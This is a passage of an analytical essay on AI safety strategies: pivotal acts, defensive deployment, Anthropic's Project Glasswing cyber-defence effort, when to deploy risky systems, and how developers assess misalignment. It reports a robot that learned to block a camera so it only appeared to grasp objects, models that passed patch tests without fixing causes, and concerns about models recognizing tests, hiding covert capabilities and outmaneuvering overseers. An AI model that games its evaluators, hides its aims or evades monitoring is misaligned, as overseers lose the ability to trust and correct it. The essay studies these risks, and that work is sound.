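Critch also found a gap in the argument for such plans. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he would change "the group allows" to "the world allows". The group need not act alone, so it does not follow that it should attack its rivals' hardware. Before it has an AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger and who can then help bring in regulation. Critch does want humanity to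 have tools for destroying hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AGI developers to be the ones planning to build them.

He is right that the conclusion does not follow from those two premises. A defender of pivotal acts can repair the argument by adding that governments will not act in time, but would then need evidence for that.

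### A pivotal process instead

Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), separates the outcome from the way people reach it. His example is an "AI immune system" that makes the whole internet much more secure and uses a network of pulse emitters to shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it.

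Critch thinks a process would be safer because the world would change piece by piece. He also thinks it would be easier, because nobody would alarm others by planning to transform the world alone, and no chief executive would have to employ people who think that way. Such people might one day leave with the company's AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the company. He accepts that a process would involve very difficult coordination problems, and he does not predict that people will solve them.

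Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounds less scary only because it is vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He added that he had used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are. Other readers objected that software able to recognize a rogue AI would probably be complicated enough for a superhuman hacker to break into. They also said that a false alarm could set off an emitter, and that the system might have to strike China or Russia if the suspected AI was there.

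These are good objections to the immune system, but Critch offered it only as a simplified example. They are weaker against the idea of a process. States that agreed to take part could each enforce the rules on their own territory under their own laws, so nobody would have to attack them. A coalition might still have to coerce countries that refused, just as a single project would, but force that many governments use under published rules is less frightening than force that one company plans in secret. The coalition could also manage with a weaker AI, because political support would achieve some of what a single project would need its AI to do.

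Barten's own proposal, the "gentle foom", combines an act with a process. An aligned AI on the verge of rapid self-improvement would demonstrate what it could do, warn people of the danger, tell them that regulation could prevent it, and switch itself off without harming anyone. People would then decide for themselves whether to regulate AI. This avoids suppressing humanity, but somebody must first align an AI capable of becoming a superintelligence. It could also backfire, because a convincing demonstration of power might make governments want that power and race to get it, in which case the act would not have been pivotal.

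### Whether a small group may decide

When people asked whether a small part of humanity should have so much control over the future, Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, agreed that a competent worldwide collaboration would ideally steer the transition to AGI. Since there wasn't one, he thought the task fell to whoever could prevent the catastrophe. He also doubted that a committee would do it well.

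Soares thinks this permits a small group to end the danger but not to decide what the future should look like. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago. In his view, the group should make the world safe from AGI, then hand the larger questions to some process that lets people's moral views keep developing.

He expected such restraint partly because there would be no need to hurry once nobody could destroy the world. Alignment researchers had also already thought about how to hand over the decision, and all the serious ones he knew of wanted to do so. He thought any team competent and sane enough to solve alignment would understand why it should not rule.

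Soares's reply largely answers the worry that a pivotal act must make the people who carry it out permanent rulers. He also disputes Critch's claim that outsiders can help, because he does not expect society to organize itself in time. But his reply does not address the harm that comes from planning the act. Rivals cannot check a promise of restraint, especially one from people who are preparing to break into their data centres. The problems with hiring, suspicion within the team and pressure to act early also remain.

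The argument about the team's sanity applies to researchers, but a company's owners or a government might give the orders. A respondent in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* quotes an older article's warning that an AI that carries out specific tasks for people tempts its users for as long as they have it, whereas a sovereign AI mainly tempts its makers during development.

The state might also step in. A questioner asked Yudkowsky whether the authorities would arrest the team and confiscate its AGI as soon as it acted. He said he did not know how to solve this problem, though it looked much less impossible than alignment. He could not see the owners or government of any big laboratory knowingly going along with a pivotal act. The most plausible route he could think of was an emergency pact between the head of a laboratory and a country such as Singapore. The questioner replied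 that major governments would be very tempted to take the AGI from a small country.

### If the first AGI can manage only sabotage

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, optimistically assumes that the first AGIs reliably follow orders. If takeoff is fairly slow, he argues, the first one will not be able to build nanomachines that melt chips. It would have to hack into existing projects to sabotage them, then maintain elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try. A government would be more likely than a company to try, but the risk of nuclear war would also be higher.

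Past sabotage suggests a serious possibility that a pivotal act would fail. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, destroyed only about a tenth of them, even though its creators knew exactly which equipment they were targeting. A pivotal act would have to reach every serious AGI project in the world, including its backups and spare machines.

Herd expects that if nobody carries out a pivotal act, more and more people will have AGIs that can improve themselves. Eventually, one of these people might tell an AGI to hide, grow stronger and take over. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which whoever attacks first probably wins and new players keep joining.

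One reader saw a contradiction here, because if the first attack wins, it must also be able to stop everyone else from building AGI, so a pivotal act can't be that hard. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody. This seems right, because an attacker who doesn't care about casualties has options that a careful project would rule out, so the careful project has the harder task if their AI is equally good. Herd also fears that people will put off the act until it would be even bloodier, or that the worst actor will carry it out.

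He hopes the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI will be frightened enough to declare a global moratorium. They would share the benefits of their AGI widely to win over other governments, and use the AGI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. That would be a pivotal act by a coalition, which is close to what Critch wants.

### If no laboratory plans one

In 2022, Critch was glad to report that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to favour pivotal acts. But an aligned AGI that leaves other projects alone does not stop them from building an unaligned one. If fourteen projects each carry an independent 5% risk of catastrophe, making one of them perfectly safe raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe only from 49% to 51%.

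Something else then has to deal with the other thirteen. Suppose it is regulation strong enough to keep advanced AI away from everyone except a few trusted laboratories. Governments could then keep advanced AI away from those laboratories too, and the world would be safe from unaligned AGI even if nobody ever solved alignment. On this argument, people who want to prevent extinction should work on regulation first.

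The argument is good, but it makes regulation sound simpler than it is. Powerful countries might accept only rules that exempt their own laboratories. An aligned AGI could also help inspectors find secret projects, or protect people from unaligned systems without shutting anything down.

### Where the original advocates stand now

The people who developed the idea no longer expect that anyone can align the AI it requires. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it does not matter whether good or bad people build superintelligence first, because an AI does not acquire its builders' good intentions and nobody knows how to instill them. They thus reject the strategy's premise that a careful project can make its system safe. In *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), MIRI describes its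 work since 2024 as informing policymakers and the public about the risks and the need for a global halt.

Yudkowsky still wants to stop everyone from building superintelligence, but he now wants governments to do it. He wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026, after somebody threw a petrol bomb at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He mainly argues that unlawful violence cannot prevent superintelligence, because other researchers and companies would carry on. He argues that only force that is lawful, predictable and applied everywhere could work, including an airstrike on an illegal data centre if diplomacy failed. The essay does not discuss what an aligned AGI might do, so it does not retract his case for pivotal acts.

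One respondent in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* calls an international ban a pivotal act in its own right. A ban could meet Arbital's definition if it made a lasting difference. Another respondent understands Yudkowsky to believe that people can delay superintelligence by perhaps a decade or two at best, and would then still need a different plan.

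## Using safe AI to defend against unsafe AI

In defensive deployment, careful developers stay ahead and use safe AI to limit the harm from careless developers. This is less drastic than a pivotal act because nobody would have to take over the world or destroy anyone's chips. The AI could also be useful long before it was capable of either.

### Racing through a minefield

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed the best-known version in 2022 as an answer to what he called the deployment problem. The problem is what a developer should do when it is close to building extremely powerful and possibly dangerous AI. Rushing might cause a global catastrophe, but if the developer waits, somebody less careful might cause one instead. Even if it builds an AI that is both powerful and safe, it still has to decide what to do about everyone else. Karnofsky compared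 this to a race through a minefield where a single mine could kill all the runners.

He divided companies and governments into cautious actors, who take the risk of unaligned AI very seriously, and incautious actors, who don't. He hoped that the cautious actors together would always have the power to "contain" the incautious ones, meaning to stop them from deploying unaligned AI, stop that AI from causing a catastrophe, or both. Cautious actors can't do this by giving up AI development, because the incautious actors would then have the more powerful systems.

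Containment requires less of any one project than a pivotal act does, because many cautious actors can share the work and some dangerous AI can exist without causing disaster. But unlike a pivotal act, which only has to succeed once, containment has to keep working for as long as anyone is careless with AI.

Karnofsky listed six kinds of action that cautious actors could take, and thought AI could help with all of them:

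1. Alignment research makes the cautious actors' own systems safe. They might start with limited AI that has no ambitious aims, have it do safety research, and use the results to make more capable systems safe.
2. Threat assessment means measuring how dangerous AI systems are and showing other people. AI could help to work out how events might lead to disaster and build demonstrations of the danger, which might persuade a doubtful developer to slow down.
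3. To avoid a race, two companies that would both prefer to go slowly could collaborate or merge. They could also let each other's AI look for signs of danger in their work, ideally with AI designed to pass on nothing else.
4. Selective information sharing means spreading safety methods widely while guarding anything that would help the careless catch up, above all a model's weights. AI could find and close the security holes through which a thief might get in.
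5. Global monitoring means that governments look for dangerous projects and stop them. AI could help them search, and could even interfere with the projects they found.
6. Defensive deployment, in Karnofsky's narrower sense, means releasing an AI only once it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and then releasing it urgently. If safe AI has already closed most security holes, an equally capable unaligned AI will find fewer to exploit. It will also find it harder to make money and gain allies when it has to compete with safe systems.

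Global monitoring is hardly mild if it includes using AI to sabotage foreign projects. Critch's warnings about suspicion and racing would apply to such sabotage as much as to a pivotal act. The plan stays mild only if it relies mainly on the other five actions.

Karnofsky did not expect companies to do all this for profit. Making an AI safe enough to sell may take much less work than making it reliably safe, because training can remove the bad behaviour customers would notice and leave dangerous aims hidden. Even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, some of the many developers might not make the extra effort. He also warned that developers will be biased towards thinking their own systems are safer than other people's. A developer with that bias can use the plan to justify releasing almost anything.

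### Later versions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed the idea in *AI for AI safety* (2025), which describes two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. In the other, AI improves people's ability to make systems safe, assess the risks, and hold back development when the risks are too high. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to keep pace with the capabilities loop. His hopes rest on a "sweet spot", a period when AI is capable enough to help a great deal but cannot yet overpower the people using it. A fast takeoff could make that period very short.

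Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the defending AI should not be an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without having goals of its own. It could act as a guardrail for other systems by estimating the chance that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, and blocking the action if the chance was too high. This would avoid some of the danger of using a powerful agent to guard other agents. However, a guardrail only works on systems whose developers install it, and careless developers are the least likely to do so.

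### A trial run in cybersecurity

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, is the closest anyone has come to trying this strategy. Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was very good at finding flaws in software and working out how to attack them. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026), Anthropic thought a general release would probably be a disaster for cybersecurity, so it shared the model with more than 40 organizations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The plan was to find and fix flaws in important software before anyone else had an AI that could exploit them.

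The main danger here was people misusing AI, rather than an unaligned AI acting by itself, but the reasoning is the same as Karnofsky's. A developer used its temporary lead to strengthen other people's defences, and enough of the results are public to see how well this worked.

#### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic estimated that another company would take six to eighteen months to release a model similar to Mythos Preview, but OpenAI came close in less than one month. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, succeeded in three of ten.

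Mythos pulled ahead again in later AISI tests. A newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5, and was the first model to complete a second, harder simulation. AISI's test networks were small and undefended, and the AI started with access to them, so these results don't show that either model could break into a well-guarded company.

OpenAI also put strict limits on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave only vetted defenders a less restricted one. For protection against criminals, the more important date is when a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download, comes out. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months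 behind on cyber* gave a similar figure for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat the leading American models on a test of finding known flaws, which is the part of the work that defenders do, but trailed two of them at developing attacks.

In November, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it to Anthropic's June model, and notes that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and that nobody can recall it. So the defenders had less than a month before a competitor nearly caught up, and about seven months before anyone could download a comparable model.

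#### Who had access

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The project had reached about 200 organizations, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need tools this good.

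Adding partners helps protect more software but also gives more people the chance to misuse the model or let it leak. Axios reports that the White House urged Anthropic not to widen access, citing national security. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that, by October, the company had merged the project with its programme for vetting security professionals and offered three levels of access.

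#### What the defenders found and fixed

The model found flaws quickly. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and its partners had already found more than ten thousand serious ones. Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months.

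Repairs were much slower in open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and reported flaws to their maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patched ones as of 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic had listed 37,966 possible flaws and reported 5,087, and maintainers had patched 629 (Anthropic, 2026).

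The number of reported but unpatched flaws therefore tripled in less than six months, from about 1,500 to about 4,500, while maintainers patched roughly a hundred a month. At this rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if nobody reported another flaw. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are wrong or describe things that maintainers don't intend to change, but it would have to be much smaller for maintainers to clear it during a seven-month head start.

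Anthropic's critics give a lower number of fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes a review by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Both 217 and 629 come from Anthropic. According to KIberblick's German analysis, *Glasswing* (2026), maintainers have released fixes for 629 flaws, while Anthropic's public ledger lists 217 as "fixed". Neither number includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and ends its review with an advertisement.

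VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasizes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, while Anthropic's list grew by nearly 12,000 findings. The broader count of patched flaws stood at 421 in September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), so it rose by 208 in those two months. Even by that count, Anthropic's models found more than fifty new candidates for every flaw that maintainers patched.

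In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. AISI's tests suggest that Mythos was better than other models at carrying out attacks, though they don't settle whether it was also better at finding flaws.

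### Why repair was slow

Once the AI has found a possible flaw, somebody has to reproduce it, check that nobody has already fixed it, and write a report. A maintainer then designs a fix and releases it, and users install it. AI made finding flaws much faster, but people still did most of the remaining work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) reported that the company's staff and contractors had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws.

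A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic's May update. Maintainers were already too overloaded for that pace to be enough, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that repaired their own code did better. Customers of one Anthropic security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a less capable model than Mythos. Having staff with the time and authority to change the code seems to have mattered more than having the best AI.

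The reports also varied in quality. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. With so many flaws rated as severe, maintainers can't tell which to repair first.

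Having AI write the patches too could shorten the queue, and many Glasswing partners do this. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) found that two leading models seldom produced a complete fix when asked to patch six complex, serious flaws. The models often blocked only some of the ways to attack a flaw or passed the tests without removing the cause, and sometimes they changed how the program behaved. The cases were deliberately hard, and newer models may do better. Somebody would still have to check the patches, so part of the queue would move from writing patches to checking them.

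A patch protects users only once they install it. Until then, it can put them at greater risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw is. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that an open-weight model could turn published fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

### What a head start buys

The strategy's fourth premise is that the first system can restrain later systems or withstand them. Glasswing had nothing to do with restraining anyone, so it is evidence only about withstanding. For any particular flaw, the head start helps if

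time to find + time to check + time to fix + time to install < length of the head start.

AI greatly reduced the time needed to find flaws, but it shortened the other three steps much less. A more capable model would not have helped much unless it also sped up those steps. A lead in AI therefore protects people only to the extent that they have installed the defences, so a project could be far ahead of its rivals and still leave most of the world exposed.

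A head start can also create some danger. An undiscovered flaw is safer than one that thousands of people know about and nobody repairs. This is a reason to add repair capacity before searching for more flaws, but not a reason to stop searching, because attackers with similar AI would find many of the same flaws.

So far, attackers have exploited only a small share of the recorded flaws, but the number they exploit is rising. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that the share exploited by attackers had stayed near 1.4%. Because the total more than doubled while that share held steady, the number of exploited flaws also more than doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400.

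VulnCheck counted 442 flaws in the standard public catalogue that Anthropic was credited with finding, and knew of attacks on only two, a smaller share than average. However, most of the flaws were recent, and attackers may not have needed them. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had seen no increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws by September, and guessed that criminals were doing well enough with years-old ones. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical flaws the following month, named "Black October", that strained the specialists who respond to attacks. Lambert sees the strain partly as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now trying to repair the internet.

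### Does software favour the defender in the end?

Anthropic hopes that AI will eventually give defenders a permanent advantage. A program has a limited number of flaws, and its developers can search for them before release, while attackers have to wait until afterwards. If both sides have the same AI, developers who search thoroughly and fix every flaw leave attackers nothing to find.

However, a more capable attacker may find flaws that the defender's AI missed. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Defenders would therefore have to keep searching with models at least as good as the attackers', and Karnofsky's requirement that the cautious stay ahead would apply indefinitely.

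Mathematical proof can solve this problem for some kinds of flaw. A proof can show that a program has a certain security property for every input the proof covers, and no attacker, however intelligent, can find a flaw that a correct proof has ruled out. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic announced that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it first had to patch bugs it found.

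People don't need to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a simple program can check it. Writing proofs is therefore a particularly good job for an AI that may not be aligned. But a proof covers only the properties that someone has thought to state. For example, one of the Claude proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a certain library can't crash with a memory error, but only for inputs up to a set size. No proof about code protects a company whose employee gives away a password. Users also have to install the verified version, as they would a patch.

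Some defences don't depend on knowing about a particular flaw. Requiring a second form of identification at login, setting networks up securely and keeping detailed logs all make attacks harder or easier to detect. These precautions are old and need no advanced AI, so there is no reason to wait for a head start before adopting them.

### Biology and persuasion

An unaligned AI, or a person misusing one, could also attack with a pathogen. The gap between designing a defence and delivering it is even wider in biology than in software. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but Western regulators did not authorize the first vaccines until December, and most of the world's population waited longer still. AI could shorten the design stage further without saving much time overall. Copying a software patch costs almost nothing,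 but people have to manufacture, transport and inject every dose of a vaccine while the virus spreads by itself.

Searching for weaknesses in advance is also much less useful in biology. Mozilla can fix a flaw that defenders find in Firefox, but nobody could patch the human immune system if they found a design for a dangerous new virus, so the discovery might help attackers more than anyone else. A biological Glasswing would do better to focus on defences that work against many diseases at once, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring sewage for unfamiliar pathogens, filtering indoor air and stockpiling good masks. AI can help improve these defences, but the protection they provide depends mostly on construction, manufacturing and law, which take years. A seven-month head start would be long enough to plan them but not to build them.

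Persuasion is different again, because it is unclear what would count as a repair. People can be misled because they change their minds in response to what others tell them, and they need that ability to learn from others. Defenders could use AI to detect networks of fake accounts, check claims, or warn someone that a caller is probably a machine, but they have no equivalent of rerunning an attack to confirm that it now fails. People who distrust the company or government offering the defence would also probably refuse to use it.

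An AI that is good at talking people out of false beliefs is probably also good at talking them into false ones. Defenders who got it early would have a powerful means of influence, and outsiders would have trouble telling protection from propaganda, whereas a software maintainer can at least read a patch before accepting it.

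## How safe the first system must be, and how anyone could know

The strategy's third premise requires a project to make its system safe and also to know that it is safe. These are separate achievements, since developers could align a system by luck and have no way to tell, or be confident in a system that was not aligned. A system with bad aims could also be harmless for a while because it wasn't capable enough to pursue them effectively.

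A robotics experiment shows how easily people can become confident in a system that isn't aligned. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects. People judged its attempts through a camera, and the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The robot learned this without anyone building it to deceive, because its training rewarded whatever looked right to the judges, and appearing to grasp the object was easier than grasping it.

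It is much easier to show that a system is safe if it is too weak to do harm but, as Yudkowsky argued about pivotal acts, a system able to stop other developers isn't weak. Muehlhauser and Salamon made a similar objection to the AI Nanny. An AI that can break into a rival laboratory's computers can probably also outmaneuver its own overseers, who trust it more and have already given it access to their machines.

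How aligned the first system must be depends on its job and how well people can check its work. An AI that writes machine-checkable proofs needs hardly any trust. An AI that patches software needs more, since a human reviewer might miss a deliberate flaw. An AI that decides which foreign data centres to disable would need a great deal, because nobody could check its judgement in time or undo a mistake.

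### When to deploy

No test will show that a powerful system is free of risk, so a project has to decide how much risk to accept. That amount depends on what might happen while the project waits.

Suppose that deploying the system now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe but removes the risk from rivals. More safety work would cut the system's own risk to 4%. In the meantime, there is a chance r that a rival causes a catastrophe first. If the project waits, the total risk is the chance that a rival causes a catastrophe, plus the chance that no rival does but the project's own system later does:

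r + (1 − r) × 0.04

Waiting is better if this is less than 0.10, that is, if r is below 0.06/0.96, or 6.25%. More generally, if the system's own risk is a now and b after waiting, the project should wait only if r is below (a − b)/(1 − b).

| Own risk now | Own risk after waiting | Wait only if r is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 4% | 6.25% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |

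The limit on r is never higher than the system's present risk. If r is above 10%, a project with a 10% risk should deploy at once, even if a little more work would make its system perfectly safe. The rule can justify very dangerous launches. Under the rule, someone who thinks rivals have a 60% chance of destroying the world during the wait should launch a system with a 50% chance of doing so. Yudkowsky's willingness to accept a pivotal AGI with a slightly less than 50% chance of killing a billion people makes sense only if the alternative is about that bad.

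The rule is biased toward early deployment because it assumes that the first system removes all of the risk from rivals. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but thousands of known flaws remained unrepaired. If early deployment removed only half of the risk from rivals during the same period, deploying now would carry a total risk of 0.10 + 0.90 × r/2, and waiting would be better whenever r was below about 12%.

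The calculation also treats an unaligned first system and a rival's unaligned system as equally bad. A rival's system might appear in a world where governments and other powerful AI systems could fight it. An unaligned first system would already have the job of stopping anyone who could fight it. This is another reason to wait a bit longer than the calculation alone would support.

However, the extra safety work might reveal that the system is unfit to use, and the project would then have used up its lead and have no first system. This is still better than launching an unaligned system, but it means that waiting doesn't reliably lead to a safer launch.

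### Why developers will get the numbers wrong

The risk from rivals, r, has to be estimated from how far they have got, how careful they are, and how dangerous their systems would be, all of which they have reasons to hide. A developer's estimate of the risk from its own system depends on tests that it designed, run by people whose careers and share values depend on the result.

Karnofsky warns that developers will think their own systems safer than other people's. This bias is especially serious here because it leads a developer to underestimate its own risk and overestimate r, and both errors favour launching. Suppose a developer believes that its own risk is 10% now and 4% after waiting, and that r is 8%. It deploys because it believes the total risk of waiting is about 12%. If its own risk is really 20% now and 8% after waiting, and r is really 4%, it has accepted a 20% risk when waiting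 would have brought the total to about 12%.

Financial incentives push in the same direction. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition leads every frontier company, not only Anthropic, to underinvest in safety because falling behind costs too much.

Good intentions can distort the estimate too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a long defence of Anthropic by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. His strategy is to raise standards across the industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and he has concluded that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. He may well be right, but somebody who believes this will count every month of delay as a loss for safety as well as for profits. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin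 had made one of the criticisms Amodei was answering, that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

Companies do sometimes wait despite commercial pressure. Amodei lists the delay to Mythos among Anthropic's costly decisions, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after a series of incidents that summer. These examples don't show that the companies waited long enough.

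Even if developers were unbiased on average, the first to launch would tend to be the one that had most underestimated the risk. Suppose five developers each have a system with a true risk of 20%, and each would launch if it estimated the risk at under 10%. If each has an independent one-in-five chance of making that error, the chance that at least one of them launches is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It gives a developer a reason to be less confident in its own estimate if others with similar systems have held back.

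The estimate of r can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a rival has an equally risky system and plans to launch it during the wait. Then r is 10%, which is above 6.25%, so the project launches without waiting. The rival can make the same calculation and reach the same conclusion. If both had waited and one had then launched, the risk would have been 4%.

### The dangerous valley

Partial progress on safety can make the world less safe. If a system is obviously unaligned, its developer won't deploy it, because a disaster would hurt the developer too and the system probably wouldn't be useful. If it is very well aligned, deploying it is fine for everyone. In between, the risk may be low enough for the developer to accept but too high for society. Guest and colleagues call this middle range the "dangerous valley".

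For example, suppose a developer gains 1 from a successful launch and loses 4 in a catastrophe. It gains on average as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 20%. Society also gains 1 from a successful launch but loses 99 in a catastrophe, so it gains on average only if the risk is below 1%. The valley runs from 1% to 20%. While the system's risk is 30%, the developer doesn't launch it. If alignment researchers then cut that risk to 10%, the developer launches, and the risk to the world rises from almost nothing to 10%.

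A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the developers too, which gives them a reason to be as careful as anyone else. This would narrow the valley, but only for developers who believe in the risk and care about the far future as much as the rest of society does. Guest and colleagues add that a developer may enter the valley without knowing it, because the true risk is so uncertain.

Unlike an ordinary company, a careful project expects its launch to save the world from everyone else, so its people have moral as well as commercial reasons to accept a risk. If they overestimate r, they can enter the valley believing that they are doing their duty.

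Most of the remedies give someone other than the developer a say. A government could require a licence for risky systems, or limit access to the largest computing clusters so that fewer developers can enter the valley. Strong security around the weights would keep thieves from making the decision for everyone. Guest and colleagues also recommend that developers keep the ability to withdraw a system after launch, for instance by running it on their own computers and giving users access over the internet. That works well for a chatbot but is harder with a system meant to withstand sabotage by capable opponents, since the same defences may also stop its developers from withdrawing it.

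A licence to launch may also come too late, because a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous during training or limited internal use. The decision about the valley therefore has to come before training begins.

### What developers could tell in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models up to mid-July, is a good example of how a developer argues that its systems are safe. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". It bases the second claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained these particular models, and tests of the models themselves. Anthropic thinks each of these alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely"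 or "somewhat unlikely".

Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and each test catches 80% of misaligned systems and never raises a false alarm. Passing one test lowers the chance of misalignment to about 5%, and passing three independent tests lowers it to about 0.2%. But if the misaligned systems that pass the first test are always the ones that can recognize a test, they will pass all three, and the chance stays at about 5%. Anthropic lists models' ability to recognize tests among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that abilities and inclinations change suddenly as models grow.

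In October, METR, an independent organization that evaluates the safety of AI systems, published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell, based on examples that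 Anthropic had left out of the public version.

This is fairly reassuring about the models of July 2026 but discouraging for the strategy, because METR's judgement rested mainly on limits that the first system would have to outgrow. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had already raised its own estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

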